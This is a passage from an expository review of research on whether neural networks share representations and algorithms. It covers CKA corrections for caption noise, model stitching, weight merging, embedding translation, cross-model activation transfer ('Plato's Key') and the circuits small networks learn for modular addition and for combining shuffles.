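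Noise in the captions complicates both sides' comparisons. People describing the same photograph mention different things, so a model's vector for a caption reflects the writer's choices as well as the scene. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions per scene to estimate what CKA would be without this variation. He models the measured CKA as the CKA between average vectors for each scene, multiplied by a reliability factor for each kind of data. A reliability of 0.5 for a model's caption vectors would alone reduce an underlying CKA of 0.65 to a measured CKA of about 0.33.

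For eleven language models compared with DINOv2 on photographs, raw CKA scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.52, while corrected scores ranged only from 0.64 to 0.67. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters had a higher raw score than every model with seven billion, because it gave similar vectors to different captions of the same scene. After correction, it scored slightly below the Pythia models. Raw CKA fell as the Pythia models grew, mostly because the larger ones were more sensitive to wording. Whether the corrected score rose or fell with size depended on the dataset.

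This matters for the size of the gap as well as the trend. On photographs, DINOv2's corrected agreement with the most similar vision model from another family was only about 0.06 higher than its agreement with large language models. Kutlu had set 0.05 in advance as the smallest gap that would count, and the result was too close to that threshold to decide. But the correction applies to CKA, which is barely sensitive to near neighbours. With good enough captions, the broad geometry of vision and language models may well nearly match while the nearest neighbours of individual inputs still differ.

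Research outside images and text has also not settled whether global or local agreement follows ability more closely. *The Platonic Brain* reports that EEG models that did better on a decoding test fairly consistently had higher CKA with vision and language models, especially language models, while neighbour overlap had no consistent relation to performance. Gröger and colleagues found the reverse. A convincing test of global convergence would have to fix in advance which layers are compared and how the vectors are prepared, use several captions per scene, and include enough model sizes to establish a trend, and none of these studies does all of that.

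## Swapping internal states between models

Researchers test whether one network can use another's representation by running the first network partway, passing its internal state to the second and checking whether the second can finish the task. Nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA do not show this.

This test can disagree with a similarity score in either direction, as two examples from Bansal and colleagues show. Adding a thousand random coordinates to a network's state lowers its CKA with other networks, but a second network can still use the state if a simple map discards the extra coordinates. Shuffling the image positions in a convolutional layer's output, in the same way for every image, leaves CKA unchanged but destroys the spatial layout that the later layers need.

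### Stitching and what the connecting map can hide

The usual way to swap states is called stitching. To test whether network A can use the early layers of network B, researchers do the following:

1. Train A and B separately, then freeze all their weights.
2. Cut both networks after a chosen layer.
3. Connect B's early layers to A's later layers through a simple map, usually a linear one.
4. Train only this map, to reduce the loss of the combined network on the task.
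5. Subtract A's own test loss from that of the combined network. The difference is the stitching penalty.

If A misclassifies 7 percent of images and the combined network misclassifies 9 percent, the penalty is two percentage points. A penalty near zero means that B's state contains the information A's later layers use, in a form the map can convert. The penalty can be negative when B's early layers are better than A's.

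The map has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues checked this by replacing B with an untrained network. The penalty was high, especially at deeper layers, so their map was not learning the task by itself. When they retrained all of A's later layers instead of training a single map, they could no longer use the test to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

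Near the output, even a linear map can successfully stitch together two networks that have nothing in common except the labels they assign. Suppose both networks sort pictures into ten classes, and by the last layers each class has become a tight cluster. If the centres of B's ten clusters point in linearly independent directions, a linear map can send them to any ten points, including the centres of A's clusters.

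A map trained on the task can also produce states that A never would but that happen to lead to the right label. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls such maps overly forgiving. Training the map to reproduce A's own state is too strict, because it penalises differences that A's later layers ignore. As a compromise, the paper proposes requiring the map to make A's later layers go through nearly the same states as when A runs alone.

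Similarity and stitching are still related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the quantity on which CKA is based, to bound the error after stitching. High alignment can therefore guarantee that stitching works, but stitching can also work when alignment is low, as the example of the random coordinates shows.

### Early stitching results

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers, which are trained maps that connect the first layers of one network to the later layers of another. Lenc and Vedaldi replaced the first layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with those of other networks. The original AlexNet's top label was wrong for 43 percent of ImageNet photographs. With another network's layers and no stitching layer, the error was above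 99 percent. With a stitching layer, the error returned to 43 percent when they replaced only the first layer, whichever network the new layer came from.

Deeper layers were less interchangeable. When Lenc and Vedaldi replaced all five convolutional layers, the error was 50 percent with layers from a network trained on ImageNet and 65 percent with layers from one trained to recognise places. Early layers thus seem general-purpose, while later ones depend more on the task.

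Bansal and colleagues found closer agreement seven years later. For networks that differed only in their random starting weights, stitching at any layer added at most about 3 percentage points of error. Stitching networks trained on labelled photographs to networks that had learned their features without labels added at most about 5 points. For one such pair, the similarity score CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, which would have suggested much larger differences.

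Early layers trained on 25,000 images also reduced the error of a network trained on 10,000, and those from a wide network helped a narrow one, but not the reverse. This is evidence that stronger networks learn improved versions of the same features. However, a network trained only to tell animals from objects matched an ordinary ten-class network only in roughly the first half of its layers, much as Lenc and Vedaldi had found.

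Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, removed the need to train a connecting map by representing each item as its cosine similarities to a fixed set of reference items, called anchors. Suppose an item has the vector (3, 4) and the anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosines are 0.6 and 0.8. If another network rotates everything by 90 degrees and doubles it, the item becomes (−8, 6) and the anchors (0, 2) and (−2, 0), but the cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8. A later network trained on one encoder's cosines can therefore accept cosines from another encoder it wasn't trained with, provided both encoders have processed the same anchors.

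Moschella and colleagues tested the idea on about 20,000 English words in two older sets of word vectors, Word2Vec and FastText. A word's original vectors in the two sets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.01. With 300 anchors, the average rose to 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other set was nearly always the word itself. Still, only about half of a word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both sets.

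### Averaging weights after reordering the units

These methods all pass states between networks, whereas Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tried to merge the networks themselves by averaging their weights. This usually fails because the order of units is arbitrary. For example, averaging the small network described earlier, 3 ReLU(2x) + 5 ReLU(−x), with its reordered copy gives two identical units, ReLU(0.5x), each with an output weight of 4. The merged network returns 16 instead of 24 for x = 4, and 0 instead of 20 for x = −4.

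Ainsworth and colleagues therefore reorder one network's units first. Their fastest method uses only the weights. It goes through the layers in random order, reorders each layer's units to best match the other network while keeping the remaining layers fixed, and repeats until nothing improves. They then move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above the average of the losses at the two endpoints.

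After reordering, the barrier between two separately trained ResNets was zero on CIFAR-10. This is stronger evidence of a shared method than successful stitching, because reordering cannot stretch or mix the units and must match them in all layers at once. On ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier but did not remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider networks would have a lower barrier.

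They also constructed good solutions that no reordering could connect in this way. Ordinary training evidently avoids such solutions, so the agreement comes from how networks learn and not from low loss alone. Merging more than two networks is harder. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the original procedure matches each network to the average of the others, which may be a poor network. Merging the networks in pairs avoids this problem.

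### Translating embeddings without paired examples

Stitching, anchors and most other ways of connecting networks rely on inputs that both networks have processed. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that needs no shared inputs. It works with text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector for uses such as search. Vec2vec takes a million vectors from each of two models, with the two sets computed from entirely different passages, and learns to translate between the two models' vectors.

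The translator is a neural network that converts both models' vectors into a common space and back out again. Four goals guide its training:

- A second network tries to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- A vector converted into the common space and back should return unchanged.
- So should a vector translated into the other model's space and back.
- Translation should preserve the inner products between vectors.

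This map is much more flexible than a rotation, but it cannot memorise which vector goes with which, because it is trained without matching pairs. Training has to find the correspondence from the shapes of the two clouds of vectors, so success is good evidence that the shapes are similar.

Jha and colleagues scored each translation by checking whether the closest of 8,192 genuine vectors came from the same passage. On text like the training data, it did in 82 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the models. The scores between three of the five models in the main comparison mean little, because all three are built on the language model BERT and their vectors already matched almost perfectly without translation. Pairs involving the other two models lacked this advantage, and their scores span the full range of 82 to 100 percent.

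The translations were less reliable on other kinds of text. The worst case was a translation from the GTR model to the E5 model:

| Texts | Average cosine similarity to the correct vector | Correct vector is the closest | Average rank of the correct vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions and Wikipedia answers (as in training) | 0.83 | 84% | 2.9 |
| Tweets | 0.80 | 53% | 13.4 |
| Medical records | 0.82 | 1% | 1,414 |

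The cosine similarity hardly changes, but matching becomes much less accurate. Medical records resemble one another, so a translated vector can land in the right region and still be closer to hundreds of wrong records than to the right one. Comparisons of images and text on larger sets of items showed the same pattern. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts for each pair of models.

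Their conjecture covers only models with the same type of data and the same objective. Balestriero and LeCun extended translation without pairs to images and text by finding a rotation between an image network and their text network without any matching captions. They then used the rotation to label photographs from 100 classes, and the correct class was among the top five guesses 64 percent of the time. Published results with language models of up to eight billion parameters reached at most 56 percent.

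### Plato's Key

An embedding is a model's final output, whereas the state in the middle of a language model is processed further by later layers. There is some evidence that these middle states differ mainly by a rotation between separately trained copies of one transformer. McCann (2026) reports that the rotation is essentially random, and that tools for picking out features in one copy failed on another until he fitted a rotation between the two. According to a forum post on the finding, *Features of SAEs are universal*, the tests covered a toy model and nine copies of a model with 70 million parameters.

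In *Plato's Key*, which Stanford's Hazy Research group released on 25 November, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used factual recall to test whether a rotation would also work between different models. When a language model reads "The capital of Germany is", its early and middle layers build a state at the word "Germany". On the standard account, later layers use this state as a key to look up "Berlin" in the weights. Cheng and colleagues took a donor model's state at "France", converted it, and put it in place of the recipient model's state at "Germany". The transfer had worked if the recipient then answered "Paris".

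The conversion is a rotation and a single change of scale. Let z be the donor's state, and let μ_A and μ_B be the average states of donor and recipient over a set of training facts. The state given to the recipient is:

μ_B + sR(z − μ_A)

Here R is the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that best aligns the two models' centred states, and s is the ratio of the recipient's overall spread to the donor's. Suppose the donor's average is (2, 1) and its state for France is (5, 1). Subtracting the average gives (3, 0). If R is a quarter turn and s is 2, rotating gives (0, 3) and scaling gives (0, 6). Adding the recipient's average, say (10, 10), gives the swapped state, (10, 16). When the models have different widths, R also has to discard some of the donor's dimensions or leave some of the recipient's unused.

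R and s come from a direct formula, with no gradual training. Cheng and colleagues calculated them for each pair of models from fewer than 5,000 facts, used a second set of facts to choose which layers to swap, and tested on subjects that appeared in neither set. In total they used 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors, and 20 pairs drawn from 12 language models in eight families.

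| State put into the recipient | Recipient gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|
| Its own state for the other subject | 55% (median over pairs) |
| Donor's state, rotated and scaled | 41% (median over pairs) |
| Random or shuffled rotations | 2.2% at most |

Swaps between models should be compared with the 55 percent, because even the recipient's own state for "France" often failed to change its answer. Other positions or earlier layers may still have carried information about Germany. By that comparison, a state from another model was about three quarters as effective as the recipient's own. The lowest score for any pair was 34 percent, far above the controls.

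More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation. A regularised linear map did better in one pair and worse in 11, and a small trained neural network had the same results. With its scale corrected, the linear map did better in four pairs and worse in three. So the agreement is not an artefact of a powerful connecting map. But a rotation in 4,096 dimensions still has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, which is why the tests on new subjects and the shuffled controls matter.

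Chaining two rotations, from one model to a second and then to a third, kept a median of 99 percent of the direct rotation's accuracy. Using only the 256 strongest directions in each model kept 74 percent. Rotated states also recovered 18 percent of what Cheng and colleagues call dark memories, facts that the recipient stores but fails to recall when asked. Controls recovered at most 1.1 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026).

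The experiment covers only one task, answering short factual questions, and its largest model had 27 billion parameters. The main results use only facts that both models already recall, so they provide little evidence about whether one model could pass on knowledge the other lacks. All 12 models were also trained on text, probably much of it the same.

### Has anyone validated the hypothesis?

Two days later, the AI researcher Andrew Trask (2026) drew much broader conclusions in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*. He takes the result to mean that networks are converging on the same neurons and that AI companies are spending billions of dollars on near-copies of one AI. If so, he argues, companies could build models far more cheaply by transplanting old neurons and training only the new ones. He also argues that progress would speed up for a while, then level off as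 new concepts ran out, and that runaway self-improvement would be less of a danger.

Much of Trask's argument goes beyond the experiment. Cheng and colleagues transplanted a temporary pattern of activity but no weights. A rotation mixes all the coordinates of a state, so the result doesn't show that individual neurons match either. The recipient model already knew the capital of France when it answered "Paris." To support Trask's point about cheaper training, someone would have to move weights into a model that lacks an ability and show that the model gains it. Trask supposed, rather than measured, that 99.99 percent of neurons are shared.

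The experiment also didn't test the central prediction of Huh and colleagues, that agreement grows as models improve. The published scores show no obvious trend of this kind. With the same 8-billion-parameter recipient, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma donor scored 41 percent and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma donor scored 35 percent. Trask's conclusion about self-improvement would be doubtful even if all current models shared every concept, because what they share doesn't limit what later systems could discover.

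Trask's claim about interpretability is better supported. If a simple map translates concepts between models, some of what researchers learn about one model's internal states should help them interpret another's.

### From shared states to shared effects

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026), from the same month, comes closer to testing how models use their internal states. It assigns every word a direction in a model's internal state. Averaged over many texts, moving the state slightly in the direction for "elephant" increases the model's tendency to say "elephant" more than an equally small move in any other direction does.

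Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two models on some words, then used it to map the directions for other words from one model to the other. Between language models, the rotated directions steered the recipient 92 percent as well as those from the best linear map. The method also worked across types of data. They took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in a language model trained only on text, rotated it and added it to the image part of a vision-language model. When shown a photograph of a dog, that model answered "elephant".

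That model had learned from images paired with text, which might explain the match. But rotated word directions also raised the scores for the matching classes in image classifiers that had never processed text, even for classes left out when fitting the rotation. This is better evidence of how a model uses a state than a similarity score is, because it shows how the state affects the output. It still shows only the combined effect of all the later layers for small changes, which two models could produce through different steps.

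Other transfers have failed despite good alignment. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) tested a transfer from a language model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million from the same family. The linear map between their states fitted well, but the transferred states did not help the larger model answer questions that require several steps of reasoning. Both models are very small by current standards, so the failure may not apply to larger ones.

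### Agreement before and after a decision

Usama and Chang (2026) argue in *Convergence Without Understanding* that language models share how they take in a problem but not how they reason about it. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They took each model's point of decision to be the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Across pairs of the 14 smaller models, the similarity of internal states, measured by CKA, averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

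*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. The paper's interpretation is that training drives models apart from a common starting point set by their architecture. The type of architecture also predicted CKA in the middle layers better than the company or the source of the training data did, though a nearest-neighbour comparison was inconclusive.

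These CKA scores may be inflated, because Usama and Chang used uncorrected CKA on a few hundred problems at a time, with states that have thousands of dimensions. Under those conditions, the score expected by chance is higher. They acknowledge this risk and checked some results with nearest-neighbour overlap. The overlap was also higher for untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435, so CKA's bias cannot fully explain that result.

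A more likely explanation is that an untrained network roughly preserves the surface similarities of its input, so two problems that share many words get similar states in any untrained network. Trained models have to replace some of that surface structure with something more useful, so their states can be less similar overall even when the models share more of what they have learned. The stitching controls support this explanation, since a trained network's later layers could not make good use of an untrained network's state.

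The drop after the decision is harder to interpret. Elsewhere the same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Murphy and Brostow used a version of CKA corrected for the number of items and found that agreement between language models on single words was still 0.76 in late layers. Late layers also prepare the next word of the reply, and instruction-tuned models open their replies in different ways, so some of the divergence may come from style.

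Usama and Chang found that on science and common misconceptions, models' internal states were more alike on problems that most models got wrong. In mathematics, they were more alike on easy problems (CKA of 0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that few correct procedures exist for arithmetic, so models that succeed must use similar ones. They offer this explanation after the fact, and similar states would not confirm that the models use similar procedures.

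### Whether a shared key means a shared procedure

The two versions of the formula program described earlier reach 10,100 by different methods before halving it. Both would still return 5,050 if someone swapped that number between them. The swap would show that the number plays the same role in both programs, but not how either one computed it.

Plato's Key does this kind of swap and shows that a state for "France" in one model can, after a rotation, play much the same role in another. The two models may still differ in how their early layers build the key and how their later layers use it to look up the answer. The state may also not act only as a key. If the donor's state for "France" already contains "Paris", the recipient might read the answer directly from it. Swapping in a state for a fact that the recipient has never learned would help to separate the two explanations, since a correct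 answer would then have to come from the donor.

To show that networks share a procedure as well as compatible states, researchers would need to match several successive states and show that each has the same effect on the next. Stitching at every layer provides partial evidence, but each layer gets its own trained map, and the maps may not be consistent with each other. The merged ResNets come closest, because one reordering matched the units in every layer and the averaged network still worked, but those networks shared an architecture and a training recipe. These studies report no comparable result for language models of different designs, so the evidence from swapping supports compatible states much more strongly than it supports a common algorithm.

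## Modular addition: one task, several circuits

To compare algorithms directly, researchers need networks small enough to work out every step of the computation. Much of this work uses modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock. Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). In general, the sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 8 comes between 7 and 9. The network usually learns a vector, called an embedding, for each token. It outputs a score for every possible answer. Researchers often use a prime modulus p, such as 59 or 113, instead of 12. They train the network on some of the p² possible sums and test it on the rest to see whether it has learned more than a list of answers.

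### The clock circuit: adding angles

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) explains how small transformers solve modular addition. The networks place the numbers on a circle and turn addition into rotation. On a clock, for example, 8 is 240° clockwise from the top and 6 is 180°. The angles add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.

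The network works with coordinates instead of angles. A number at angle θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), so 8 is (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is (−1, 0). Two rules from trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Here the result is (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and this one. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

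Both rules multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A ReLU layer never multiplies one input by another, so it cannot do this directly. Attention can, because it multiplies the information it copies from each position by a weight that depends on the input.

### The pizza circuit: averaging points

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a second method, found in transformers with attention weights fixed at a constant value. These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but then average the two points. For 8 and 6, the average is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 210°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, so the answer is again 2.

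The doubling matters because the average can fall on either side of the centre. For example, 1 + 1 is also 2, and the average of 1 and 1 lies at 30°, directly opposite 210°. Every pair that sums to 2 has its average on the line through the centre at these two angles, and doubling either angle gives 60°. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, hence the name "pizza".

Doubling a direction needs only absolute values, which two ReLU units can compute together, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In a simple version, the network turns the average (x, y) into a new point:

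(|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2)

For 8 and 6, this gives (0.32, 0.61), which lies at 63°. The nearest hour is 2, at 60°. Zhong and colleagues found a more complicated version of this step in trained networks.

Averaging fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The average of 11 (at 330°) and 5 (at 150°) is the exact centre, which has no direction. The average of 10 and 4 is also the centre. But 11 + 5 is 4 and 10 + 4 is 2, so no later step can recover the right answer from the average alone. Pairs that are nearly opposite have averages close to the centre, and their scores are weak. If ω is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two methods score an answer c as follows:

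clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))

pizza: approximately |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos(ω(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance of the average from the centre. This distance is 0.87 for 8 and 6, but zero for 11 and 5.

Networks make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies. At frequency 2, each hour covers 60° instead of 30°, so the numbers go round the circle twice. 11 and 5 both lie at 300°, so their average does too, and doubling that angle gives 240°. Both 4 and 10 lie at 240°, so the second circle narrows the answer to those two. No other frequency can separate 4 from 10 on a 12-hour clock, because odd frequencies keep 11 and 5 opposite each other and even ones put 4 and 10 in the same place.

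With a prime such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and at every frequency each number has its own position. At frequency 1, the average of the positions of 0 and 29 is only 0.03 from the centre. At frequency 2, they are 6° apart, and their average is almost on the circle. In one pizza network, a single circle produced the right answer for 32.8 percent of sums, and three circles did so for 91.4 percent. Three more circles helped with nearly opposite pairs, and with all six the network made no mistakes.

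### Attention, width and the choice of circuit

Zhong and colleagues used two tests to tell the circuits apart. The first measures how much the correct answer's score depends on the difference between a and b, on a scale where 0 means it depends only on the difference. Their typical pizza network scored 0.17 and their typical clock network 0.85. The second measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in each number's embedding. The responses should match in a pizza network, which only averages the two embeddings, but generally not in a clock network, which multiplies them. Their similarity was 0.99 in the pizza network and 0.33 in the clock network.

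Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with attention rates between 0 (constant attention) and 1 (fully learned attention). Networks mostly learned the pizza circuit below a certain rate and the clock circuit above it. The switch came at a higher rate in wider networks. They suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, because each attention weight is still a single number.

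All the networks compared had perfect accuracy on held-out sums, so their accuracy didn't show which circuit they used. Some networks near the boundary had intermediate scores on the two tests. Zhong and colleagues infer that one network can contain both circuits, using some circles for adding angles and others for averaging.

Many successful networks did not have clean circles. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers did, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The embeddings of the others formed lines or more complicated curves. Some of those curves may be several waves mixed together, but Zhong and colleagues left them for later study. The clock and the pizza are therefore the best-understood circuits, and there may be others.

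### Do trained networks really use the clock?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and the pizza are not separate circuits. They examined the first hidden layer after attention, where the input to each unit is roughly the sum of two waves:

cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ′)

They grouped the units by frequency and treated each group's activity as a cloud with one point for each pair of numbers. If φ equals φ′ in every unit, the group's activity depends only on the sum of the two numbers' points, and the cloud is a flat disc, as in the pizza circuit. If φ and φ′ vary independently, the cloud needs four dimensions and forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case can produce the clock's circle in this layer.

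In practice, the cloud was almost perfectly flat with both constant and learned attention, even in a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each of four designs. The two shifts were usually nearly equal with either kind of attention. A design that placed the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them produced the torus.

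This is good evidence that supposed clock networks begin much as pizza networks do, but weaker evidence that they run the same algorithm. The distributions of shifts in the two kinds of transformer were only 0.03 apart by one measure, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 between either kind and the side-by-side design. But the two kinds were 0.78 apart when the distance was calculated from Zhong and colleagues' test of how the output responds to each number. Some units in the networks with learned attention also responded directly to a + b, which requires a step beyond averaging. A shared disc in one layer doesn't explain why the final scores depend on a − b so much more in one network than in the other.

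### Two explanations for networks that combine shuffles

The rotations of a clock hand form a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another. In this group the order matters, since swapping the top two cards and then moving the top card to the bottom gives a different result from doing those steps in the opposite order. A network trained to combine shuffles receives two of them and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect.

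Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for every finite group. It relies on what mathematicians call a representation, which has nothing to do with a network's internal activity. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
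2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined operation.
3. Multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes each possible answer c, and use the sum of the numbers on the product's diagonal as the score.

If c is correct, the operations cancel out and the diagonal sum is as large as possible. The clock circuit is a special case of the algorithm in which the matrices are rotations. For the answer 2, rotating by 240° and 180° and then back by 60° leaves no rotation, so the score is 2. For the answer 3, rotating back by 90° instead leaves a difference of 30°, so the score is 2 cos 30°, or about 1.73.

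Most groups have several basic representations that a network could use. Chughtai and colleagues found signs of the algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, but the choice of representations differed between networks, even among 50 with the same design and training data. They concluded that networks use the same family of circuits (weak universality) but do not learn the same circuits each time (strong universality).

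Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with shuffles of five and six items and reached a different conclusion. They found that units sort shuffles into cosets, which are sets such as "all shuffles that move the bottom card to second place". One kind of unit tests whether two shuffles in a row bring the bottom card to the top. For each position from 1 (top) to 5 (bottom), it uses these values:

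| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the first shuffle puts the bottom card | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Where the second shuffle gets its new top card | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

Suppose the first shuffle moves the bottom card to position 2 and the second takes its new top card from position 2. The values −2 and 2 cancel, which shows that the bottom card ends up on top. If the second shuffle takes its top card from position 4 instead, the sum is −4, so the bottom card does not end up on top. Twenty-five tests like this, one for each pair of starting and final positions, identify the combined shuffle without matrix multiplication.

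ReLU turns both −4 and 0 into 0, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed, and together the two units compute an absolute value. Stander and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the absolute value in 128 trained networks, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix algorithm does not predict this improvement. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both signs left it at 100 percent, as the coset explanation predicts.

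They argue that most of the evidence for the matrix algorithm fits their explanation too. The number of cosets that two shuffles share correlates with the diagonal sum in the matrix algorithm, so a network that counts shared cosets will seem to compute that sum. They found no matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where each "matrix" is a single number that records whether a shuffle is even or odd.

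Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both explanations had missed much of the networks' internal structure. They proposed an explanation that combines the two, and tested it by using it to prove guarantees about the networks' performance. They succeeded for a large fraction of the networks, but many of the rest did not fit the new explanation. So even for a task this simple, it is hard to be sure which algorithm a network runs, let alone whether two networks run the same one.

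### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) claims that all the known circuits for modular addition carry out one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one replace a large modular sum with several smaller ones if the smaller moduli have no common factors and multiply to the large one.

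Take 50 + 51 (mod 91), where 91 = 7 × 13. The two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 7, so their sum leaves 3, and the answer must be 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. They leave remainders of 11 and 12 when divided by 13. These add up to 23, which leaves 10, so the answer must also be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both series is 10, which matches 101 − 91 = 10.

Each series is a coset, and a wave of the right frequency has the same value at every number in it. At frequency 13 on a 91-hour clock, numbers that are 7 apart have the same position, so a unit with this frequency responds equally to 3, 10, 17 and so on. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors except 1, but a wave can still come close to repeating. At frequency 17, adding 7 moves the position 17 × 7 = 119 steps around the circle, which is two full turns of 59 steps plus one. The numbers 0, 7 and 14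 are therefore neighbours on the circle, each about 6° from the next. McCracken and colleagues call a set of such neighbours an approximate coset.

One frequency can't reliably separate the right answer from its neighbours, but several can. At frequency 17, an answer that is 7 too high scores 0.99, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. At frequency 3, the same wrong answer scores −0.62. Summed over both frequencies, the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one 0.37.

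McCracken and colleagues proved that about log n randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a clock with n numbers. Suppose the right answer must have at least a 90 percent chance of beating every other answer by at least a tenth of the maximum score. By their formula, five frequencies are then enough for n = 59, and seven are enough for n = 590. The exact theorem has a similar limit, because n can have at most log₂ n prime factors.

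Trained networks mostly match this description. The number of frequencies they used grew roughly with log n, and McCracken and colleagues could often replace units with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. When n was 66, which has several factors, networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets. The simplest design, with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings, was an exception and used about n/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or learned embeddings reduces the number so much.

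### One algorithm or several?

McCracken and colleagues compare their claim to breadth-first search, a method that explores linked items by visiting the nearest ones first. Programmers call it one algorithm no matter how a program stores the items still to visit. Similarly, the clock and the pizza might both implement one plan, which is to narrow down the answer with several waves and choose the number that fits them all.

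The plan rules out some methods, such as a table of memorised answers. But the definition of an approximate coset is so broad that any unit that follows a wave satisfies it, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof. The testable claims are therefore mainly that units learn waves and that networks use few frequencies. These claims don't distinguish a network that multiplies coordinates from one that averages points.

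If a researcher removes some of the circles from a pizza network, it makes mistakes mainly on nearly opposite pairs, while a clock network's accuracy does not depend on the distance between the numbers. The abstract plan can explain why both networks do well on sums they have never seen, but it cannot predict this difference. Whether they run the same algorithm therefore depends on how much a description of an algorithm has to predict.

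The connection to shuffles is even weaker, because networks that combine shuffles use cosets but their possible answers do not lie on a circle. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every finite group, but they have not tested the many groups that are neither modular addition nor the full set of shuffles of some number of items.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account that also fits the abstract plan. It studies networks with 512 hidden units that add modulo 23. Each unit settles on one frequency and gives a noisy score, but most of the noise cancels when the network adds up many units with different shifts. In the paper's simplified model of 8 + 6, the score for the correct answer, 14, stands out by 11.5, but the scores for two wrong answers, 16 (8 + 8) and 12 (6 + 6),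 also stand out by 5.75 each. These false peaks come from the same factor that makes the pizza circuit weak for opposite numbers.

He and colleagues also found that they could replace ReLU with the absolute value or with squaring after training and keep 100 percent accuracy. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4 percent. The absolute value and the square are the same for x and −x, so the networks evidently rely on the part of ReLU that has this symmetry. Stander and colleagues' networks for combining shuffles passed a similar test. This is a more concrete similarity between the two tasks than the shared word "coset".

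### Why training produces waves

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trace the waves, which nobody programs in, to the statistics of the training sums. If both a and the answer go up by one, the sum is still correct, so the main forces on the weights have the same pattern at every point of the clock. Waves are the natural building blocks of such patterns, and different frequencies grow almost independently during training.

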